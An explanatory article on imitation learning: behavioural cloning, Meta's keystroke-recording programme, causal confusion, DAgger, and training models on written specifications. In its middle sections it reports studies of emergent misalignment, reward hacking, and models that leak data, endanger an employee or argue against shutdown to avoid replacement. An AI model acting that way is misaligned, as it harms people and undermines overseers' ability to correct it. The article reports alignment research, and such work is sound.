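# Can an AI trained on a human operator's work be kept to that operator's standards over time?

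## What does it mean to train an AI on an operator's work?

Imitation learning builds an AI system from records of someone doing a job. A developer logs a driver's steering, a claims handler's decisions or an office worker's clicks, and trains a model to act as that person did. The operator is the person, or group of people doing the same job, whose work is recorded. The method suits work that people do well but cannot easily write down as rules, and the developer doesn't need to invent a numerical score for good work. It leaves open whether the model will still do the job in a way the operator would accept once it works alone, and perhaps after more training.

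### From pilots to office workers

In the 1990s, Donald Michie, Claude Sammut, Ivan Bratko and colleagues developed the simplest form of imitation learning, which they called "behavioural cloning". They wanted to automate the skills of people who control machinery. Bratko (2000) wrote in *Modelling operator's skill by machine learning* that operators of complex systems often cannot fully describe what they do but can demonstrate it. Sammut gave the example of cranes that load containers onto ships. The load swings on a rope, and standard control theory could not supply the best way to move it quickly, yet some crane drivers did much better than others, and better than automatic controllers.

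In 1992 Sammut, Michie and two colleagues tested the idea on flying. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along the same route, from take-off through a series of turns to landing. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reports that each time a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged the new setting together with the airspeed, altitude, heading, angle of the wings and other readings, producing about 90,000 events. A program then searched each pilot's log for rules linking the state of the aircraft to the pilot's next action, and the researchers ran those rules as an autopilot. One take-off rule amounted to "if the plane is moving and the nose is still low, pull back hard on the stick".

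The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly, partly because the program had discarded many of the pilots' slips and corrections. But the researchers had given the program a lot of help. They divided the flight into seven stages and used hand-written code to decide when one stage ended and the next began. They also had to guess what the pilot had been reacting to, because people take a second or more to respond and pilots often act on where the aircraft is about to be. They therefore paired each action with the state of the aircraft some moments earlier.

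The clones had no representation of what the actions were for. Bain and Sammut write that a clone "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the range of the recorded flights. *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, by Suc and Bratko, also reports that controllers learned as a direct mapping from states to actions were often brittle. Suc and Bratko got better results by learning two things separately: the path along which the operator steered the system, and how the system responded to the controls.

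Developers now want comparable records of office work. OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors to upload real spreadsheets and presentations from previous jobs (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta tried recording the work as it happened.

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on their work computers. The software captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional screenshots, according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta said it wanted to improve its models at things they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and, more broadly, to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. At first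 staff could not opt out. Many objected, some because passwords and private documents might appear on their screens and some because they expected the agents to replace them. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Paul's *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). Three weeks later it halted the programme after sensitive employee data turned out to be accessible to everyone at the company, according to Paul and Singh, also writing for Reuters. By mid-September more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap MCI, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme came back. It had not explained whether it used the data to train a model, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*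 (2026).

### How the training works

In a hypothetical example, a claims handler at an online shop approves or refuses refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle stopped working after five weeks. The shop's written limit for refunds is thirty days, but the customer has bought from the shop for years, and the handler approves the request. One demonstration consists of everything on her screen, including the request and the order history, and her decision to approve. She might produce 40,000 demonstrations in a couple of years.

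A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, not the shop's written refund policy. The handler has a policy too, although nobody has written it down. Out of a hundred requests much like the one about the kettle, she might approve eighty and refuse twenty. The model's policy is a calculation that takes a description of the request and produces probabilities for "approve" and "refuse". A very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, determine the result.

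Behaviour cloning sets those parameters by training the model to predict the handler's actions. The training program gives the model the situation from one demonstration, and the model returns, say, a probability of 0.5 for each action. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the handler's actual choice more probable. If she approved, the model might give approval 0.51 next time. The program does this for all 40,000 demonstrations, usually several times.

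The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the handler's actual choice. The error is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large error. Suppose the hundred kettle-like requests all look the same to the model. If it gives approval a probability of 0.5 each time, its average error is 0.69. Raising the probability to 0.95 lowers the average only to 0.64, because each of the twenty refusals then adds a much larger error. The average error is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives approval a probability of 0.8, the handler's own rate.

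So training moves the model's probabilities towards the handler's frequencies, whether her twenty refusals came from good judgement or from tiredness. The model's behaviour then depends partly on how the shop uses those probabilities. If the software always takes the likelier action, it will approve all hundred requests. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will approve about eighty, though not necessarily the eighty she would have chosen.

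For work that involves language, developers today usually start with a model that has already learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on the handler's records. This lets the model draft the reply to the customer as well as make the decision, since writing a letter is a long series of small actions, each of them the choice of the next word or piece of a word. Where the handler's records are thin, the model relies on patterns from its earlier training, which came from a great many other people.

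Reinforcement learning trains the model towards a high score, called the reward, instead of towards the handler's choice. The shop might give the model a point for each request that closes without a complaint and subtract something for the money paid out. The model tries out decisions, and training makes the ones that led to higher rewards more likely. The model can become better than the handler this way, at least at whatever the reward measures. It can also learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the people who set it did not want. For example, if customers rarely complain after long, confusing refusals, such refusals will score well.

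Developers often combine the two methods, first cloning the operator to get a model that can do the job passably, then improving it with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the operator's behaviour influences the training only if the developer deliberately keeps it in, for example with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

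### What "the operator's standards" can mean

People use "training an AI on an operator's work" in at least three senses. The AI could be trained to do what the operator does, to pursue what she is aiming for, or to do what she would approve of if she thought about it. In refund work, these start to differ fairly quickly.

Suppose the handler refuses more requests on Friday afternoons, when the queue is long and a refusal takes less paperwork. The log records those refusals, but her aim is to pay honest customers and turn away dishonest ones. If she reviewed a week of her files on a quiet morning, she might decide that several of the Friday refusals were wrong. She might also decide that she has been too generous to long-standing customers, which would change her aim as well as her decisions.

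A pilot can keep an aircraft level by adjusting the throttle, which Bain and Sammut call the preferred way, or by repeatedly nudging the nose up and down. The two methods produce very different logs, so Sammut and colleagues built a separate autopilot for each of their pilots, and each clone learned from one person's style. That is a sensible way to get a working copy, but someone still has to judge the flying to decide which style is better.

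Approval on reflection comes closest to the ordinary idea of a professional standard, meaning what the operator would accept as work well done. It is also the hardest of the three to collect. Actions are already in the log, and a developer can sometimes infer an aim from them or ask the handler. But someone has to show the handler particular decisions to learn which she would approve, and her verdict may vary with how much she knows about the case and how the question is put. If the operator is a team of twelve, they may not agree. The shop's owners may want something different, such as fewer refunds, and a model that gives them what they want can fall short of the handler's standard without malfunctioning.

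A record of clicks is mostly evidence of what people do, such as which menu item an employee chose. It only occasionally shows whether the employee was happy with the result. A record of people stepping in to correct an agent is more informative, because a correction is at least some evidence of what the person will not accept. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote to staff in April that he wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene", Reuters reported.

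### Three sources of drift

Drift is any growing gap between what the model does and the operator's standard, whichever of the two has changed. It can come from errors in copying, from later training for performance, or from a change in the operator or the job.

Even a good clone gets some decisions wrong, and once it works alone, its decisions affect which requests it receives next. Suppose the model approves claims for missing parcels a little too readily. As word spreads, more people claim that their parcels never arrived, some with stories the handler never came across. Her records don't cover those requests, so the model is more likely to get them wrong, which attracts more of them. Researchers use the term distribution shift when a model meets situations unlike those in its training records. The flight clones failed in the same way when they left the range of the recorded flights.

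Even a model that copied the handler's work very well can depart from what she would have done after further training. The shop wants faster decisions and fewer complaints, so it trains the model further with a reward for both. Some of the resulting departures will be improvements she would be glad to adopt, and others will be like the confusing refusals. Both kinds increase the reward, so the shop can't use it to tell them apart.

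The gap can also grow while the model stays the same. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes running a model from training it. A running model can take in new information, act on it and even keep a memory of past cases without any change to its parameters. The refund model will therefore read a customer's latest letter, but unless someone retrains it or gives it new instructions or notes, it will keep weighing such letters as the handler did when the shop made the records. Meanwhile, the shop may start selling second-hand phones, or the handler may become stricter after a wave of fraud. She may also leave, and then the shop has nobody to ask. Meta, for example, was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce in the same spring that it began recording its employees.

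A shop that sees complaints rising may not know whether the model copied the handler's work badly, learned the wrong behavior from its reward, or is correctly applying her rules from two years ago. The remedy depends on the cause. Training on more of her old records might fix a copying error, but it would entrench the problem if she has since changed her mind. If the reward is at fault, further training on it will make things worse.

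## Does the model learn the operator's standards or only the operator's habits?

Behaviour cloning adjusts a model until its predictions match the operator's choices, but more than one rule nearly always fits those choices. The rules look identical until a case comes up where they lead to different choices.

Suppose now that the claims handler has a good reason for her Friday refusals. When a request arrives without a receipt, she writes to the customer and puts the file aside. At four o'clock on Friday she refuses every request that still has no receipt. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she approves all the other requests, and does so earlier in the week. Her 40,000 demonstrations consist of 37,000 approvals and 3,000 Friday refusals.

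She refuses because the receipt is missing, and Friday is only when she gets round to it. But in the records the two always occur together, so a model can predict every decision by checking either the receipt or the day. It could also learn to refuse only when both conditions hold, or whenever either does.

| Rule the model could learn | Errors on the 40,000 records | Friday at four, receipt attached | Tuesday morning, no receipt |
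|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if there is no receipt | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| Refuse late on Fridays | 0 | Refuse | Approve |
| Refuse only if both are true | 0 | Approve | Approve |
| Refuse if either is true | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |

Another two years of records would not distinguish between the four rules if she kept to the same routine. Neither would the usual test, in which the developer holds back a few thousand demonstrations and checks how well the model predicts them, because the held-back files come from the same weeks and the same pile.

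The two rules lead to different decisions once the model starts work. It has no pile and decides each request on arrival, so on its first Tuesday it gets requests without receipts, which she never decided on a Tuesday. If it learned to decide by the day and time, it pays them, and on Friday afternoon it refuses people who attached everything.

Real logs are messier, and a few exceptions will usually point to the right rule, but they may have little effect on training. Suppose she refused 30 of the 3,000 requests on other days. A model that relies on the time might give refusal a probability of 0.05 in those cases, for an error of about 3 on each one. Spread over 40,000 records, that raises the average error by only 0.002. Further training might correct the rule, or the model might simply memorise the thirty exceptions. The outcome depends largely on which clue is easier to use. The time is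 a clean number on every record, while the receipt may be a photograph that is hard to read.

### When more information made the copy worse

Researchers call this problem causal confusion. The clone relies on something that accompanies the operator's decision instead of on what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recorded images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A second network, which can't see the dashboard, has to rely on the view of the road and drives well.

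The researchers tested the idea on five simple tasks, including playing Pong and making a simulated one-legged robot hop. For each task, they trained two identical networks on the same computer-generated demonstrations. One network saw the normal view, while the other also saw the demonstrator's previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The previous action is a good guide to the next one, because a player who is moving the paddle up is usually still moving it up a moment later.

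The extra information made the clones worse. They needed many more demonstrations to match the clones without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the clone with the extra information was better at predicting held-out demonstrations but scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Dequan Wang and colleagues' results on driving in a realistic video game. Wang's team trained one policy with a record of the car's recent path and one without. The policy with the record was better at predicting driving held back from training, with an error score of 0.83 against 0.99, but it did worse on all three driving measures. It covered 145 units of distance against 269, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision figures varied widely. A shop that chose between two refund models by how well they predict the handler's old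 decisions could easily pick the wrong one.

De Haan and colleagues proposed to find the real causes by experiment. They trained one network that could act as many clones, each ignoring a different set of inputs. Then they either asked the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the clones disagreed most, or ran the clones on the task and compared their total scores. On the hopping robot, a few dozen trial runs closed most of the gap. But asking the demonstrator didn't work in the video games, and the method depends on first separating the input into independent factors, which is much harder with a customer's letter than with the position of a paddle.

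Two questions would be enough to identify the claims handler's rule, provided someone realises which two to ask. If she says she would refuse a Tuesday request with no receipt, only two of the four rules fit her answer. If she also says she would approve a Friday request with a receipt, only her actual rule fits both answers.

Later researchers found causal confusion in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that can see the recent past and learn to repeat whatever the demonstrator did last. Its remedy specifically targets the previous action and needs no trial runs during training. A refund model could make the same mistake. On Fridays the handler's refusals come one after another, so a model that sees the last ten decisions might learn to refuse whenever the previous decision was a refusal. Once the last ten decisions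 are the model's own, one refusal could lead to a run of refusals.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, lists more examples. Some driving policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Some general-purpose robots tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert during training, which is expensive. One of the papers it cites rejects this diagnosis and attributes the problems to the way the clone's own actions change the situations it faces. The robotics paper treats the problem as unsolved under either explanation.

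### What a model learns from bad work

In the receipt example, the handler's decisions were sound and the model risked misreading them. Her records also contain work she wouldn't defend, such as refusals she made because they took less paperwork. A model trained on those records will copy these faults. Experiments since 2025 show that a language model can also learn much more from such faults than the faults themselves.

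Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe experiments they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Every answer was code with a security hole, given without comment or warning. As one would expect, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

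The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about other things. It gave illegal and violent advice, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers like these 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

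In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed, so the researchers suspect that the model generalises from the intent the answers seem to show, and not just from their content. If they are right, a model trained on an operator's records also forms some picture of what sort of person does this work, and that picture can be wrong or unflattering.

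Many other kinds of bad work have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model may answer some questions badly and others normally. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice give more harmful recommendations.

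The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on a selected 5% of the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a different 5%. A developer who removes most of the bad files from a log might therefore leave in the ones that do most of the harm.

One explanation is that the model already learned to play unpleasant characters from the many in its training text. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into interpretable parts, called features. One feature, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad answers. Strengthening it made the misalignment worse, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona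 Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues ran similar tests on four open models. Amplifying a single feature made previously well-behaved models give up to 62% misaligned answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that matched those features, they found stories about villains and domination. Still, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as contested, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

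The effect is fairly easy to undo, at least in these experiments. The OpenAI team reversed it by fine-tuning on a small amount of good data, even when that data covered unrelated subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low rates of the effect after a second round of training on good answers, for most combinations of bad and good subjects. Preventing the effect while still teaching the narrow task has proved harder, and no method that *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reviews manages this completely.

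Betley's results may only partly apply to a claims handler. In the main experiment every answer was bad, while the handler's log has some bad refusals among thousands of decent decisions. Most of the experiments also used text written by another AI. Betley and colleagues mention a study in which wrong answers written by people did cause broad misalignment, but the models also became incoherent, so it is harder to tell what they had learned. A refund model seems unlikely to start praising Nazis because its operator refused some claims unfairly when she was tired on Fridays. A milder effect seems more likely, in which the model learns from a few hundred unfair refusals that brushing people off is part of the job, and starts writing evasive letters too.

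### Actions, goals or approval

A developer who wants the model to learn the handler's reasons could train it to pursue the goal behind her actions, earn her approval, or follow a written standard, instead of training it to match her actions. These choices lead to different results on a request she has never dealt with, such as when a customer asks for a refund without a receipt but attaches a bank statement that shows the payment to the shop.

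A clone decides a request by its resemblance to past ones, and this request might resemble those with a receipt or those without. Copying still has an advantage, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes in his essay *Against mimicry* before arguing that copying fails. An agent that predicts what its user would do, and does that, "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't carry out an elaborate plot unless its user would. Christiano also thinks some common objections can be answered. For instance, if people are bad at a task, the model can copy a person working with another AI's help.

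His own objection concerns cases where the machine cannot match the person exactly. He imagines someone teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, whereas it can knock them over in the same way the person does.

The closest copy of the person is then a robot that always fails, which matches the person 5% of the time. If the robot stacks the blocks slowly on half its attempts, the match falls to 2.5%, and if it always stacks them, the match is zero, because the person never takes ten seconds. The logarithmic error used in behaviour cloning is also lowest for the robot that always fails, because the records contain no slow successes and any probability the model gives to one increases the error. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks,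 even slowly, but has never stacked them slowly themselves.

The refund model could end up in the same position. Suppose that in doubtful cases the handler usually calls the customer and occasionally just refuses the refund. If the model can't make calls, it can copy only the refusals. The handler would much prefer that it email the customer and wait for a reply, but her records contain no such emails for it to learn from.

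For routine refunds, a defender of imitation would seem right to say that this only shows what goes wrong with a poor copy. A language model can do nearly everything a handler does at a screen, at least as fast as she can, so it would rarely have to fall back on her failures. But the developer still has to find the exceptions, and the training error won't reveal them, because a model that always refuses when the handler would phone may already be the closest match available.

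Christiano concludes that the sensible response is to have the machine maximise something after all, such as an inferred goal or a person's rating of its actions. In his view, this was also the only response that people understood well.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to infer a goal. The developer takes a range of possible scoring rules and calculates how likely the handler's decisions would be if she were trying to score well under each one. The developer keeps the rules that make her decisions likely, and the model then chooses actions that score well under them. If the remaining rule is "pay people who really bought the item here", the model accepts the bank statement, which is presumably what she would want.

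But goals are no easier to infer than rules. Her records might fit "keep regular customers spending" equally well. The developer also has to assume something about her mistakes. If she always does what she wants, her hurried refusals on Friday afternoons must mean that she likes refusing people on Fridays, but they may just be mistakes, and the log alone doesn't show which. Even a model with the right goal might pursue it by means she would never use, such as searching customers' social media for signs of dishonesty.

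Christiano has proposed an approval-directed agent instead. The agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. For the bank statement, the choices might be to approve, refuse or ask for a clearer copy. The shop would give the handler the full file and plenty of time to rate some options like these, then train a model to predict her ratings.

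The operator can give high marks to things she has never done, so the model can send an email that she never had to send. She also judges methods, not only results, so she would give a low rating to a search through social media even though it might catch more fraud.

The main objection is that the model acts on an estimate of the handler's approval, and choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to favour options that are overrated. Suppose the estimates miss her true rating by about half a point on a ten-point scale, at random, and all the options are equally good. The best-looking of four draft letters will then seem about half a point better than it is, and the best-looking of 10,000 will seem nearly two points better. Searching for high estimates is one way reward hacking can arise. The handler herself might consider two drafts, and a clone of her stays close to the sort of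 letter she would send, but the clone also copies the faults in her ordinary behaviour.

Causal confusion doesn't go away either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which a model learned a reward from people's preferences between pairs of examples. In three robot tasks, it learned the wrong features even with many comparisons, however the researchers collected the preferences. If all the decisions the handler rated highly happened to come with long, polite letters, the model might learn to reward length. She also can't mark down errors she doesn't see, and a refusal based on a misread bank statement may look reasonable to someone who reads only the letter.

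### Writing the standard down

The shop could also write the standard down, as the large AI companies do for their general-purpose models. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and in October 2026 it reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use their judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, but still keep to what people intend and accept human oversight.

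OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses a problem similar to that of the bank statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody foresaw. OpenAI also objects there to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something a person might regret, but it shouldn't treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. This is a reasonable objection to an approval-directed agent, which bases every action on such a guess. A refund model that followed the Spec would do better to raise the bank statement with the shop, or at least to make clear that it was going beyond its instructions.

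Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the document is broadly sound but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. A shop's refund rules could easily have the same weakness if their examples were all as obvious as refusing a refund to a customer who has no receipt and never bought anything.

The Spec also has an order of authority. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The claims handler isn't in this order, even though the refund model learned from her, so her standard counts only if the shop writes it into its instructions.

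Writing a standard down doesn't make a model follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The company says it is exploring new ways to train them on the Spec. Some published experiments suggest what might work.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written standard could settle what demonstrations leave open. The researchers prepared conversations in which an AI prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A liking for either cheap things or American things could explain these preferences. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation and trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about a different specification. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. When asked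 about art, transport and fashion, the copy trained on the affordability specification preferred the cheaper items. The other copy took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the receipt and the clock, except that here the documents resolved it. In principle, the shop could do this too, by having the model read about why the handler refuses before it sees her refusals.

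Li and colleagues then tested the method on more serious behavior. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. One model did something like this in 68% of trials before the training and 5% after it, and another went from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning on good examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more examples, this simpler method matched the full one on one of the two models.

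The researchers also compared three specifications built on the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that added the reasons for them, and one that added many detailed sub-rules. Reasons and sub-rules both reduced bad behaviour, but reasons did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to excuse what they were doing. One model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives an example, in which a model described its own deletion as the sort of irreversible action that a rule told it to avoid. The article also notes that the researchers looked at only one kind of misbehaviour and hadn't tested the method under reinforcement learning.

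Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, report a similar result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with a model that misbehaved in 22% of a set of fictional dilemmas. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced much the same temptations and did the right thing, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas, worked at least as well, though it looked quite unlike the test. But the examples with reasons came from a different prompt and may have been better written in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

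De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a simpler test on a small model. They taught it to put the final answer to mathematics problems in a box, then checked whether it did so for other questions. It boxed 10.3% of its answers when trained on examples alone, and 94.5% when every example began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box. They also tried a sentence unrelated to boxes, which said that the question was one of a larger set. With that sentence the model boxed 62.5% of its answers, and they have no explanation for this. The 94.5% result is therefore weaker support for teaching reasons than it may seem, also because the sentence about boxes is closer to a general rule than to a reason.

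They also found that reasons help bad behaviour spread. A model that had learned to argue against being shut down did so most strongly in new situations when its training answers had explained why its survival mattered. If the handler's stated reasons are poor, the refund model may apply them more widely than she did.

*R^3* (2026) compares two robot models, one that learned to reason in words and one that only imitated examples. Imitation helped little on unfamiliar tasks and sometimes made the robot worse. The reasoning model generally did better, but it was also trained with reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the difference.

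The evidence favours collecting both the claims handler's records and her reasons. If a shop tells its model only "no receipt, no refund", the model will probably refuse a customer who has a bank statement instead. If the shop adds that it needs to know the customer bought the item there, the model has grounds to approve the refund. The claims handler may not be able to give reasons for everything, since skilled people often can't describe what they do, as Bratko observed of machine operators. But she could write a one-line reason beside a few hundred of her refusals, which would give the model information that a log of her clicks doesn't contain.

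Further training may undo what the model has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy took models trained in the way Li and colleagues used and fine-tuned them again on harmless, unrelated material. This could erase the good behaviour while leaving the models' general abilities intact. The behaviour survived better in models that had been trained on the explanatory documents first, or whose training had included some of their own ordinary answers. A shop that retrains its refund model every few months would need to check each time that the reasons still affect the model's behaviour.

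## How do small copying errors grow when the model works alone?

A refund model can learn the right rule from the handler's records and still occasionally make mistakes. Suppose a developer tests it on held-out records and finds that it chooses a different action from the handler's at one step in a hundred. The situations in those records arose from the handler's own decisions. Once the model works alone, a single mistake can lead to situations unlike those in the records, where it may make many more. This change in situations is called distribution shift.

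### Why a 1% error rate can cost a third of the work

Suppose the model opens the wrong customer's order at the second step of a long complaint. It then checks the wrong payment, writes to the courier about the wrong parcel and sends the customer a confusing reply. The handler's records contain few examples of noticing such a mistake partway through, because she rarely made one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly losses can add up. Suppose a task has T steps, and the model takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step until its first mistake. In the worst case it never recovers, so every later step is wrong too. Each wrong step counts as a loss of 1.

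The model gets the first step right with probability 1 − ε. It gets the second step right only if it has made no mistake at either step, which has probability (1 − ε)². In general, it gets step k right with probability (1 − ε)^k. Adding these probabilities over all T steps gives the expected number of right steps, and subtracting that from T gives the expected loss:

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

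If the model has a chance ε of slipping at each of T steps, and εT is small, the chance of a slip somewhere in the task is about εT. The slip is about equally likely to come at any step and ruins the steps after it, so on average it ruins about T/2 steps. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore roughly εT²/2. Doubling the length of the task doubles both the chance of a slip and the average number of steps it ruins.

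If the model recovers immediately, each slip affects only one step and the expected loss is εT. With an error rate of 1%, the two cases compare as follows.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if the model never recovers | Expected wrong steps if it recovers immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

A more accurate copy helps, but longer tasks offset the gain. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model that never recovers loses about 5 steps in a 100-step task. In a 1,000-step task it loses 368, the same share that the less accurate model loses in 100 steps.

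Ross and Bagnell's general result is that the clone's expected loss exceeds the operator's by at most T²ε. Most real work allows some recovery, so most clones should do better than that. But a shop that measures a 1% error rate on held-out records can't tell from that figure which column of the table applies to its clone.

### Having the operator correct the model's own cases

More records of the same kind may not help, because the handler's cases rarely go wrong in the way the model's do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed collecting a different kind of record. Its method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has become the standard remedy.

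At the shop, the method would start with an ordinary clone. The clone works through a batch of requests, perhaps in a test copy of the shop's system so that its mistakes don't affect customers. The handler then records what she would do next in each situation it reached, including the muddled ones. The developer adds these examples to the original 40,000 and retrains the model on the combined set. The new model works through another batch and runs into different problems, and the handler records what she would do in those situations too. In the early rounds she can also make some of the decisions herself, so that the model doesn't spend the whole batch in situations that a slightly better model would never reach.

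Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image of the track, and a simple model learned to steer from the images. A model trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't improve it. The laps were nearly all alike and contained little about how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the model almost never fell off after five rounds of about one lap each, and never fell off after fifteen rounds.

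A similar failure occurred in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the model trained to copy it had no example of what to do when pressed against one. The model sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there. It learned to get free when the training method let it get stuck and then showed it the right action.

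How much DAgger helps depends on how well the operator could recover from the model's mistakes. Suppose the model makes one wrong decision, and the operator immediately takes over and finishes the task. The mistake adds some loss compared with a case in which she made that decision as well. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest such added loss in any situation the model reaches. They prove that after enough rounds, DAgger finds a model whose expected loss exceeds the operator's by at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the models reach during training. That rate may well be higher than the error rate on her old records.

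If the operator can always correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the losses grow only in proportion to T. With u at 3 and ε at 1%, a 100-step task loses about 3 steps, compared with 37 for a clone that never recovers. But if a single mistake can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and the limit is again proportional to T².

In refund work, the model can make some mistakes that the handler can fix and others that she can't. It might ask a customer for a receipt they have already sent, which the handler can fix with an apology. If it pays £900 to a fraudster, she can still mark what she would do next, but that won't bring the money back. DAgger is a good way to teach the model to deal with fixable mistakes, but the shop needs to stop a payment like this before it goes out.

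DAgger also helps less when the model's actions hardly affect what it sees next. Ross and colleagues tested it on reading handwritten words, where the model's guess at one letter helps it guess the next. Judging each letter separately got 82% right, ordinary cloning with the previous letter as a clue got 83.6%, and DAgger got 85.5%. The image of the next letter stays the same whatever the model guessed before, so a wrong guess has only a limited effect on the next one.

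The main drawback is the time the operator must keep spending on cases that the model has mishandled. Later versions reduce this work by having a person step in only when the model seems to be going wrong, or by letting the model choose when to call the operator.

### Does cloning have to suffer quadratic growth?

The worst-case argument assumes an error rate without explaining how a model trained on actual demonstrations would come to have it. This omission matters because, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, behaviour cloning performs perfectly after a single demonstration on the same example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth.

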